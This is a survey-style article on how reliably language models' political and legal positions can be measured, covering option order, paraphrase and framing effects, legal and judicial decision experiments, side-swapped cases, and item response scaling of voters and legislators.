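Answers to opinion questions are less consistent than answers to factual ones under every kind of change, and changing the layout affects answers more than changing the wording. The consistency scores for reordered options look too low, though. A model that found the right answer regardless of its position in the list would score close to 1 on factual questions, and models in these families usually get most such questions right. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers matched the shuffled options to the original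 ones.

Other studies also find that order matters, but the size of the effect varies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models favoured later options. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to models, also reports a preference for the last option in all nine models its developers had tested. The small model Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a bias towards A, so researchers can't assume that the bias is always in the same direction.

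By contrast, *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes that covers more recent models such as Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, found that reversing the options moved the average score by only 0.03. Scores from the two orders correlated at 0.93 across models. This supports comparing overall scores, though individual answers may still flip in opposite directions.

Some checks change two things at once, so their effects can't be separated. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how far they would support tweets, then reworded the question and reversed its five-point scale at the same time. The two scores differed by 1.05 points on average, which could come from the wording, the scale or both.

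### Remedies and their limits

Shuffling the options is the easiest remedy, and it works against any preference for a position in the list. It can also make an unresponsive model look moderate. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass Test would score about 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, which looks strongly authoritarian. Averaged over four arrangements of the options and labels, the same model scores 0 on both and looks like a perfect centrist. The smallest of their eight models scored exactly what a model that ignored the statements would score. Shuffling does not correct a habit of agreeing, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. Detecting that habit requires statements with the opposite meaning. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*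 (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues that added negated and opposite versions to statements from voting advice websites. Even the larger models, which were steadier overall, had trouble with the reversed statements.

A more thorough remedy is to average over many versions of the whole prompt. For each model, Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), instructions, labels, order and other features. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, so that broad finding doesn't depend on a single prompt. But the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format still strongly affected the score, so a team that averaged over a different list of prompts would get a somewhat different position. The spread is at least as informative as the average, since it shows which differences between models are too small to interpret.

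Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave the model more context, using the answers of 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament to a voting advice questionnaire. For each politician, the prompt listed 60 questions with that person's answers, and the model predicted the answer to one more, such as whether innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. They defined bias as the gap between the model's average prediction and the politicians' actual answers, and measured how much it varied over 50 paraphrases of each question.

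When the prompt contained no examples, the bias of Llama 3.1 405B had a standard deviation of 30.1 percentage points across paraphrases. Adding the politicians' answers to the prompt reduced this to 11.5, but reduced GPT-3.5's only from 25.2 to 21.7. Haller and colleagues also replaced the real answers with random ones, which worked almost as well for the smaller models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the standard deviation was 23.3 with no answers, 16.2 with real ones and 16.5 with random ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from showing the model what a valid answer looks like. Real answers still helped the 405B model considerably more than random ones (11.5 compared with 19.9).

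The steadier number measures bias in the model's predictions about politicians, not the model's own political position. A model that predicted every politician perfectly would have a bias of zero, however left-wing or right-wing its answers were without a politician to imitate. The method suits researchers who use models to stand in for human respondents. It also allows a fair comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because base models rarely answer yes or no without examples.

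### Newer models and unsteady questions

Newer models seem steadier under paraphrase. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded political statements in English and found that the correlation between a model's answers before and after was 0.81 for GPT-3.5, 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. In Spanish, it rose from 0.82 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5.2. Outside politics, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on general beliefs such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. Each model's scores varied little when it took the survey again, and barely shifted when it was told that it was an AI agent or a philosopher. Neither test reworded the questions.

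A model's size may affect its consistency as much as its age does, and the newest models are often the largest. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions under several paraphrases of the prompt. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while larger ones rarely did. The larger group included GPT-3.5, which had often contradicted itself in the tests by Röttger and colleagues. It may have been more consistent on the motions because they propose something specific, whereas many Political Compass statements are vague slogans.

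Newer models can still be very sensitive to loaded language. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in terms associated with opposite political sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". When models chose from a list of options, changing the terms reversed the side they took in 24% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 7.3% for three commercial ones. Among the commercial models, the rate was 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Models reversed sides less often in free text.

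The researchers note that this tests framing rather than paraphrase consistency, because the two terms carry different assumptions. Loaded terms also shift people's answers. But the models' answers moved systematically towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, so the errors would not cancel out if a researcher happened to write most questions in one side's language.

Models' answers are inconsistent mainly on certain questions. Röttger and colleagues found that a subset of statements produced most of the contradictions, while on others the models answered the same way whatever the prompt. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms shifted answers most on Gaza and gun control, by about one point on a five-point scale, and least on immigration, by 0.28. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared answers in Spanish and English, five statements accounted for 57% of the total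 movement on the economic scale. Some of those five differed in substance between the official translations, so the models may have been answering different questions.

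## Rewording legal questions and changing the facts of a case

A legal question, unlike a political slogan, includes a rule, a set of facts, and two parties who want opposite outcomes. If researchers change only how the question is asked, the answer should stay the same. If they instead change one fact, the answer should change only if the law makes that fact matter.

### Nine versions of one question

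John, a contractor, has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping". He installs an in-ground trampoline for a family, their daughter gets hurt on it, and the family successfully sues him. Does the policy cover him? This example comes from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), in which Judge Newsom also consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 138 questions of this kind, taken from an earlier study of insurance disputes in which about 30 people had judged each claim.

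The researchers asked each question in nine ways. The plainest was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" In other versions, they put "no" before "yes", asked whether John was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or was not covered. In two more, they offered the outcomes as options A and B, in either order. The 15 models were GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, the largest of which were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers converted every reply into a verdict, so "no" to "is John not covered?" counted as "covered".

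Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same verdict under all nine versions. Coin tosses would have produced about eight, but the models were not choosing at random. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model said "covered" for all 138 claims under the plainest wording, and its nine verdicts split five to four on 129 of them. A model that replied "yes" or "A" to everything would split five to four on every claim, because those replies mean "covered" in five versions and "not covered" in four. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. Under the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 claims.

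GPT-4 was much more consistent, reaching the same verdict under at least seven of the nine versions on 125 claims, although it gave the same verdict under all nine on only five. Across all the models, four versions produced about two thirds of the verdicts that differed from the model's own majority. Three of the four involved disagreement or a negated statement, and the other was a lettered list. Without these four versions, the share of unanimous combinations rises from under 1% to about a third.

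Some of the shifts were large. When the statement that the models were asked to agree or disagree with changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the share of claims that the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model classified as covered shifted by 64 percentage points. For the instruction-tuned version, the shift was 46 points.

Some of these versions would confuse people too. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance?" takes a moment to understand. The people in the earlier study didn't answer all nine versions, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. A lawyer is also unlikely to phrase a question that way by accident, but someone might do so on purpose. Purushothama and colleagues borrow the term "prompt shopping" for a user with a stake in the outcome who varies the prompt until the model gives the desired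 answer.

They also compared the models with the human judgments, using *R²*, the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with the plainest wording, and the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27 under any wording. With one of the other wordings, the same Llama model's answers ran in the opposite direction to people's. In its best result, GPT-4 predicted the human majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". That figure overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between its two verdicts and reported the best of the nine wordings.

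The study extends three smaller ones. Hoffman and Arbel (2024), who argued that language models can help interpret contracts, tried 20 machine-written paraphrases on each of five disputes. Choi (2025) used 2,000 paraphrases for each of the same five disputes and found the models unreliable, in ways that depended on the model, its training and how a researcher read its output. Waldon and colleagues (2025) tested two scenarios and also found that answers were highly sensitive to phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues wrote their versions by hand because a machine-written paraphrase can change the meaning.

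None of the 15 models Purushothama and colleagues tested reasons before it answers, and they acknowledge that newer models may do better. Suttle and Lillis's results on reversed parties suggest that the problem remained in the strongest models of late 2025.

### One war crimes appeal in four versions

The best-known experiment that changes the facts of a case was first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They independently varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Each judge decided only one of the four resulting versions.

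Judges upheld the decision at a rate 45 percentage points higher for one defendant than for the other, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools, who did the opposite. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o.

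| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 federal judges | none detected | strong |
| 91 law students | strong | none detected |
| GPT-4o | strong | none detected |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the work, describes prompts that asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and prompts that told it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

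In a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) recounts, Posner argues that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning that judges publish, and have no access to what actually influenced the judges. This explanation fits the original experiment well. If judges who respond to sympathy leave it out of their written reasons, a model trained on those reasons has little chance to learn that response.

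The results for judges are less certain than the results for the model. With 31 judges, each comparison is between two groups of about 15, so the 45-point gap has a margin of error of around 30 points, and a fairly large effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. Later experiments support the weak effect of precedent more than the strong effect of sympathy. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) again found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence of a sympathy effect among 61 federal judges given a car accident case, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. It is therefore too simple to conclude that judges follow their sympathies and models follow the law.

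Posner's lecture also covers a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a cross-border dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and made occasional legal or factual errors. The AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

GPT-4o's instability on split appeals is compatible with this. A choice-of-law question has rules that lead to an answer, and in the war crimes appeal precedent favored one side. GPT-4o can follow rules strictly when a rule decides the case and still change its answer when none does. Each of Posner's experiments uses only one case, so they do not show that the model is a "formalist" in general.

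### Who decides which facts count

Suppose the city in Ruth Adler's case had banned leaflets within 300 feet of the door instead of 30. A court should be readier to side with her, because a wider ban leaves her fewer places to reach the public. A model that responds to this change is applying free speech law. Changing her biography should make no difference, so a model that responds to that is relying on something other than the law.

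A researcher needs both tests because a model that always sided with the city would pass the biography test. The models in the insurance study that gave the same answer every time were consistent in the same way. Posner and Saran's result is informative because GPT-4o ignored sympathy but responded strongly to precedent.

The law is the starting point for deciding which facts are relevant to a given question. A defendant's remorse has no bearing on whether he committed the crime, but a judge may consider it when choosing the sentence. An experimenter who writes two versions of a case has to label the difference between them as relevant or irrelevant, and that label is open to dispute. Spamann and Klöhn called their defendants' characteristics "legally irrelevant", but Posner and Saran are less sure that a good judge should ignore them. In passages that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, Posner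 and Saran argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, since judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT decided much as the students did, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals.

Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, is more cautious. She says bankruptcy judges have a limited ability to "do equity", but when the law compels a result that will make a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it".

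The comparison with students is a weak argument, because students can be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable. It is also a problem for Posner and Saran's view that the judges' written reasons do not mention this influence. A judge who departs from a rule for a good reason can usually state it, and the losing side can then challenge it on appeal, but nobody can challenge an influence that the judge does not mention or perhaps does not notice.

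An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, argues that deciding how to frame a constitutional question for a model takes the same kind of moral and political judgment as interpreting the constitution. Researchers who place models on a political scale face the same choice about framing whenever they shorten a case for a prompt, because they decide which facts to include.

### The same law with the sides exchanged

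For a left-right scale, the irrelevant fact that matters most is which political side a party belongs to. A test of this needs pairs of cases with the same rule and the same conduct, such as the two leaflet cases, one for a rent freeze and one against abortion. Suppose a model decides 200 such pairs:

| | Right-wing speaker wins | Right-wing speaker loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing speaker wins | 120 | 40 |
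| Left-wing speaker loses | 10 | 30 |

The model treats the two speakers alike in 150 of the 200 pairs, so its inconsistency rate is 25%. If it were erratic rather than partisan, the other 50 pairs would favour each side about 25 times. Instead, it favours the left in 40 and the right in 10, a gap far too large for chance. The net lean is 15 points to the left, the difference of 30 pairs divided by 200.

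*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows why the act has to stay fixed. Five chatbot set-ups scored 40 presidential actions for their long-term effect on the United States, from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, and, for Trump's, −0.67 in his first term and −2.95 in his second. The chatbots agreed closely, with two different ones giving the same action scores of opposite sign only about 4% of the time.

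The scores may reflect a partisan lean, but they could also reflect what each administration did, since the four lists contain different actions. Claude Opus 5 helped choose the 40 actions, and another selection could have produced different averages. Agreement between chatbots does not settle the question, since they could share a bias. Only attributing the same act to presidents of both parties would separate the effect of the act from the effect of the president.

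*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to swapping sides under one legal rule. With specialists' help, the researchers wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression, genocide and other violations of international law. Each scenario has an aggressor and a target, and the researchers swapped the two countries while keeping every other detail, including place names and the year. Seven open-weight models classified the act legally, rated its severity and argued for each side.

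Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two responses in each pair. It scored differences in loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 15. Long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues included control pairs of fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and of real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the mid-sized Qwen3.5.

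Another control reworded only the opening sentence of the prompt and kept the countries the same. This also produced substantial differences, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

The differences were mostly in the models' language and how they assigned blame. For some models, much of the gap came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The score therefore measures uneven treatment in general, and a model can score badly even if it reaches the same legal conclusion for both countries. The score also depends on how another model judges the answers, although a second judge model ranked the seven models similarly and hiding the country names made little difference.

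Most matched tests on domestic politics are not legal ones. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, has models argue for and against each, and measures whether the tone and helpfulness match. But Obama and Reagan did different things, so a model could have good reasons to write about them differently. It would have much less reason to treat two defendants differently if they broke the same rule in the same way.

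### What counts as reasonable

Many legal questions have no yes-or-no answer because they depend on what is "reasonable", for example how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. Researchers can therefore compare how much the answers of models and people vary, as well as each group's middle answer.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers on 25 matters, including the length of a traffic stop and the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the number they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the number they thought ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 1, without giving reasons.

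Patel and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's using three tests. They used the Brown–Forsythe test to check whether one group's answers were more spread out, based on how far answers typically fell from their group's median. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to look for any difference between the two distributions, based on the largest gap between the share of people and the share of models that answered at or below the same number. The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 50% means that neither group tends to answer higher.

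| Test | What it compares | Questions with a significant difference (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown–Forsythe | spread | 20 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | whole distribution | 23 |
| Brunner–Munzel | tendency to answer higher or lower | 19 |

All three tests found a difference on 16 questions, yet Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well. Both can be true because the models gave over 500 answers to each question, enough for a small gap to count as significant. The tests also count each model's 20 repeats as independent answers. The sizes of the differences are more informative. A model's answer was higher than a person's more than 80% or less than 20% of the time on only four questions.

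Models' answers tended to vary less than people's. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24 hours. People's answers about the right price for a permit to demonstrate in a park were typically $75 from the median, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. The models seem to treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues list the typical distance from the median for 22 questions. It was smaller for models on 13, smaller for people on five, and tied on four. The models' answers were far more scattered than people's on how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation.

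Low variation can be mistaken for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the study suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately. But a source of consistent answers near the middle of the range will nearly always be closer to the average than individual judges are.

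Patel and colleagues also report that models favoured the government and companies. The median model answer allowed 90 days of immigration detention, compared with 10 for people, and a 12-week wait for a criminal trial, compared with six. It also allowed a 12-month ban on working for a competitor, compared with six months. The median model answer for how much of its profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, compared with 15% for people.

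The models' answers may reflect a political lean, or the models may have been reporting existing law. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which is also the models' median, and California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. The prompt asked for "legally reasonable" quantities in a legal setting, so a model that recalled a statute was arguably following instructions. Most people don't know these figures. A gap between models and people on a legal question can therefore reflect legal knowledge, and a researcher who mistakes that knowledge for ideology will place the model wrongly.

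### Agreement on the philosophy behind a ruling

Judges who interpret the same law differently often disagree about how laws should be interpreted. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise these differences. Three law-trained annotators classified 220 Supreme Court opinions, the majority opinion and the dissent from each of 110 cases, on 14 questions. Each question offered two opposing approaches and a "hard to say" option. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did the same.

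The annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the labels, and the models agreed with the annotators about as often. Agreement depended heavily on the kind of reasoning:

| Where agreement was | Questions about the opinion | Between annotators | Between models and annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | strict rules or consequences; restraint or activism; suspicion of or deference to government; text or purpose; one meaning or several | 76–81% | 75–79% |
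| Low | conservative or liberal | 53% | 54% |
| Lowest between annotators | treating everyone the same or correcting disadvantage | 51% | 48% |

Trained readers and models alike thus found the questions closest to party politics among the hardest to answer from an opinion's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues told the models not to infer a philosophy from the outcome or the justice's reputation, which rules out the most obvious political clues. The contrast might be smaller if measured by kappa, since readers will often agree by default if nearly every opinion claims to follow the text.

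Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the three annotators split on a question than when they were unanimous.

### Verdict, forecast or memory

Asking a model who *should* win a case is different from asking who *will* win, since a person can think a law is constitutional and still expect the Supreme Court to strike it down. Studies of models use both kinds of prompt. Xu and colleagues gave a model the issue in a case and asked "What do you think?", which calls for the model's own verdict. Zheng and colleagues told models to predict a justice's answer. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, which falls between the two because a model could give its own view of the law or imitate the actual justices.

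The distinction matters for any scale that includes justices, because a perfect forecaster of the Court would match the majority's vote in every case. The scale would therefore place it close to the median justice, whatever its own politics.

A model may also simply remember the result. Zheng and colleagues had the models answer the legal question in each of the 110 cases before giving them any information about a judge. The answers matched the Court's 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found near-chance agreement on less famous cases with disguised names, which is consistent with that explanation, though the two sets of cases also differ in other ways.

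Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice, based on that justice's earlier opinions, and asked how the justice would decide. Each case appeared twice, once with the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once with that of the justice who wrote the dissent, so a model that ignored the profile would be right half the time. Average accuracy rose to 62%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71%. Most of the gain, about 10 points, remained without the profile's conservative-or-liberal item, so the models could use legal philosophy as well as political labels. But they predicted the dissenters correctly only 41% of the time, probably because they remembered how the Court had ruled and leaned towards the majority's answer.

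Models cannot recall the outcomes of cases that the Court has not yet decided. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025, after all four models had been released. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case.

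A forecaster who assumes that the six justices appointed by Republicans will outvote the other three gets six of nine votes right when the Court rules unanimously for the predicted side. The forecaster has 67% accuracy on votes and predicts the winner correctly without knowing anything about the case.

The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. They had apparently learned a caricature of the Court in which politics decides politically charged cases. If a model relies on that caricature when answering a role prompt, its votes will look more polarised than the justices' own.

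High accuracy is not very impressive for this term. Nielson (2026), in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*, writes that the Court decided almost every case as most observers had predicted, especially after oral argument. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) writes that human crowds have consistently forecast judicial outcomes better than algorithms, and he therefore trained a model specifically on the sitting justices.

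Language models have been worse at predicting jurors' judgments. Harrington and Stillwell gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini mock trials that involved redacted confessions, and the models repeatedly failed to match how real jurors had interpreted the evidence. The errors were systematic, so averaging over more calls would not have removed them.

Changing the prompt may not be enough to separate a model's verdict from its forecast. GPT-4o gave much the same answer in the war crimes appeal whether Posner and Saran asked it to decide the case or to predict how a panel of judges would, and its prediction did not match the actual judges' decisions. A researcher could test whether the role prompt produces verdicts or forecasts by giving a model the same undecided cases under all three prompts. If the answers to the role prompt match the forecasts wherever forecasts and verdicts differ, the model's position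 on the scale reflects how it expects the Court to rule.

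## What it takes to put two groups on one scale

Even if every respondent answered reliably, a table of answers would not show whether a justice is to the left of a voter or a language model. Researchers turn answers into positions with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Political scientists have argued for decades about when this method can be used to compare two groups.

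### From answers to a position

The method is the *item response model*. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, write the probability that a respondent says yes to an item as

Pr(yes) = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the respondent's ideal point, and higher values usually mean more conservative views. The numbers α and β describe the item. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

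An item's *cutpoint* is α/β, the position at which yes and no are equally likely. Its *discrimination*, β, determines how sharply the answers change around the cutpoint. Suppose a bill to cut taxes has an α of 1 and a β of 2, so its cutpoint is 0.5. A legislator at 1 has an 84% chance of voting for it, and a legislator at 0 has a 16% chance. If β were 0.5 and the cutpoint the same, the chances would be 60% and 40%, and we would learn much less about a legislator from a vote on the bill. Lewis and Tausanovitch give a question about someone's favourite ice cream as an example of an item with a β near 0. A negative β means that yes is the more liberal answer.

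Researchers see only the answers, so they use a computer program to search for the ideal points and item values that make those answers most probable. Like most researchers in this field, Lewis and Tausanovitch treat a "don't know" or an abstention as if nobody had asked the question. That choice would be hard to defend for a language model that refuses mainly on sensitive subjects.

### Shifting and stretching a scale

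Ideal points have no natural zero or unit, so by convention researchers set their average to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. If they do this separately for senators, using roll calls, and for voters, using a survey, the average senator and the average voter will both be at 0, whatever their views.

Any other zero and unit would fit the senators' votes equally well. Let x∗ be a senator's position on the senators' own scale, and let x = δ₁ + δ₂x∗ be the same senator's position on the voters' scale. Then δ₁ shifts the senators and δ₂ stretches them apart. Substituting this into the formula gives

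βx − α = (δ₂β)x∗ − (α − δ₁β)

So for any shift δ₁ and any nonzero stretch δ₂, an item with discrimination β∗ = δ₂β and α∗ = α − δ₁β on the senators' scale gives each senator the same probability of voting yes as the original α and β. Neither the senators' votes nor the survey answers therefore contain information about where senators stand relative to voters, unless the two groups share some items or members.

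### Correlation is not closeness

Correlations cannot show whether two groups are close together, because they stay the same when a researcher shifts or stretches a scale. In 1963 Warren Miller and Donald Stokes correlated the views of members of Congress with those of their constituents. Christopher Achen objected in the late 1970s that even a very high correlation would not show that the members' positions were near their constituents'.

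Bafumi and Herron (2007), in *Preference Aggregation, Representation, and Elected American Political Institutions*, illustrate this with a representative who always stands two units to the right of her constituency. When the voters move left, she moves left by the same amount, so her position correlates perfectly with theirs but stays two units away.

The slope of a regression line, which estimates how far legislators move for each unit of change in voters' views, has a related weakness. Doubling every score on the voters' scale halves the slope, even though nobody's views or behavior have changed. Lewis and Tausanovitch conclude that without a common scale, the slope can only be used to test whether there is any relationship.

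Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, checked whether the distinction matters in practice. He collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, so legislators and voters had decided on the same text. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random voting. Their votes also responded to opinion, as each extra percentage point of support in a district was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote.

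Matsusaka then calculated both figures separately for each law and chamber, which gave 66 comparisons. The strength of the response did not reliably predict how often legislators agreed with their districts. He uses a minimum wage of $11 to show how a government can respond to voters and still disagree with them. If voters used to want $10 and now want $11, a government that responds by adding a dollar ends up a dollar above what they want, while a government that ignores the change matches their wishes exactly.

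### Building a bridge between two groups

*Joint scaling* is the usual answer to Achen. Researchers estimate both groups' ideal points in one statistical model and connect the groups through *bridging items*, which both answer. Bafumi and Herron asked survey respondents how they would vote on bills that Congress had voted on. They linked the House to the Senate through 14 votes on identical reports that went to both chambers, and assumed that members who moved from one chamber to the other kept the same views. They also used a survey question about approval of President George W. Bush, assuming that Bush approved of himself.

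If researchers scale voters and senators separately, a bridging item has one pair of values for each group, and the two pairs imply a shift and a stretch. Here are two invented bills:

| | Voters: β | Voters: α | Senators: β∗ | Senators: α∗ | Implied stretch, β∗/β | Implied shift, (α − α∗)/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Bill B | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.3 |

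If bill A is the only bridge, the average senator is at 0.9 on the voters' scale, well to the right of the average voter. If bill B is the only bridge, the average senator is at −0.3, slightly to the left. Each bill fits perfectly on its own, because some shift and stretch will always match two pairs of numbers. With a single bridging item, researchers can therefore place the groups on one scale only by assuming that the item works the same way in both.

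With two bridging items they can test this assumption, and it fails here because no single shift fits both bills. They can't tell from the numbers which bill causes the mismatch. Perhaps the survey's summary of bill B left out a provision that senators cared about.

Passing the test would not prove the scale is sound. Suppose taking a survey makes voters answer every question as if they were half a unit to the left of how they would vote in Congress. The bridging items would all be off by the same amount, so the scale would pass the test even though it misplaced the two groups by half a unit relative to each other. A role prompt could shift a language model's answers in the same way.

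### Lewis and Tausanovitch's test

Lewis and Tausanovitch tested the assumption behind joint scaling in a February 2013 draft that they labelled preliminary, and wrote that nobody had done so before. They used two well-known datasets. The first came from a 2009 article by Stephen Jessee, who had shown a national sample short descriptions of Senate bills, such as one requiring child safety locks on all guns sold, and asked how they would vote. The survey covered 27 bills, and the average respondent answered questions about 11 of them. The average senator in the data had voted on 506 roll calls, including 23 of those bills. The second was Bafumi and Herron's, with 8,219 survey respondents, 629 elected officials and 17 bridging items.

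For each dataset, they fitted one model in which the bridging items had the same α and β for both groups, and another in which each group had its own. The table shows the share of answers that each model predicted correctly:

| | Same item values for both groups | Separate item values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Jessee's data** | | |
| All answers | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Survey respondents on bridging items | 75.9% | 76.0% |
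| Legislators on bridging items | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| **Bafumi and Herron's data** | | |
| All answers | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Survey respondents on bridging items | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Legislators on bridging items | 82.3% | 88.4% |

Overall, the separate values hardly improve the predictions. Almost all of the improvement is in the legislators' votes on the bridging items, which are a small part of the data but the part that connects the two groups. Because survey respondents greatly outnumber legislators, the shared values fit the respondents' answers and fit the legislators' votes badly.

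Lewis and Tausanovitch also report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model. The natural logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of separate values was 639 for Jessee's data, or odds of more than 10²⁷⁷ to one, and 1,257 for Bafumi and Herron's. With this many answers, even a small difference between the groups would produce an enormous Bayes factor, so the six or seven points of accuracy lost on legislators' votes are a better guide to the size of the problem.

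They then tested how much the failed assumption could affect the estimated positions. They moved all the legislators left or right relative to the voters, or changed their spread, and re-estimated the items each time. In Jessee's data, shifting the legislators by half a standard deviation, or nearly doubling their spread, worsened the fit about as much as assuming shared items had. In Bafumi and Herron's data, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation was enough to do this, as was doubling or halving the spread.

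These are not ordinary margins of error, because if the shared items worked alike for both groups, so large a loss of fit would rule out such shifts. The argument is that a researcher who accepts the joint scale's poor fit has no good reason to reject other placements that worsen the fit by about as much again. If so, few conclusions about whether legislators are more extreme than voters would hold.

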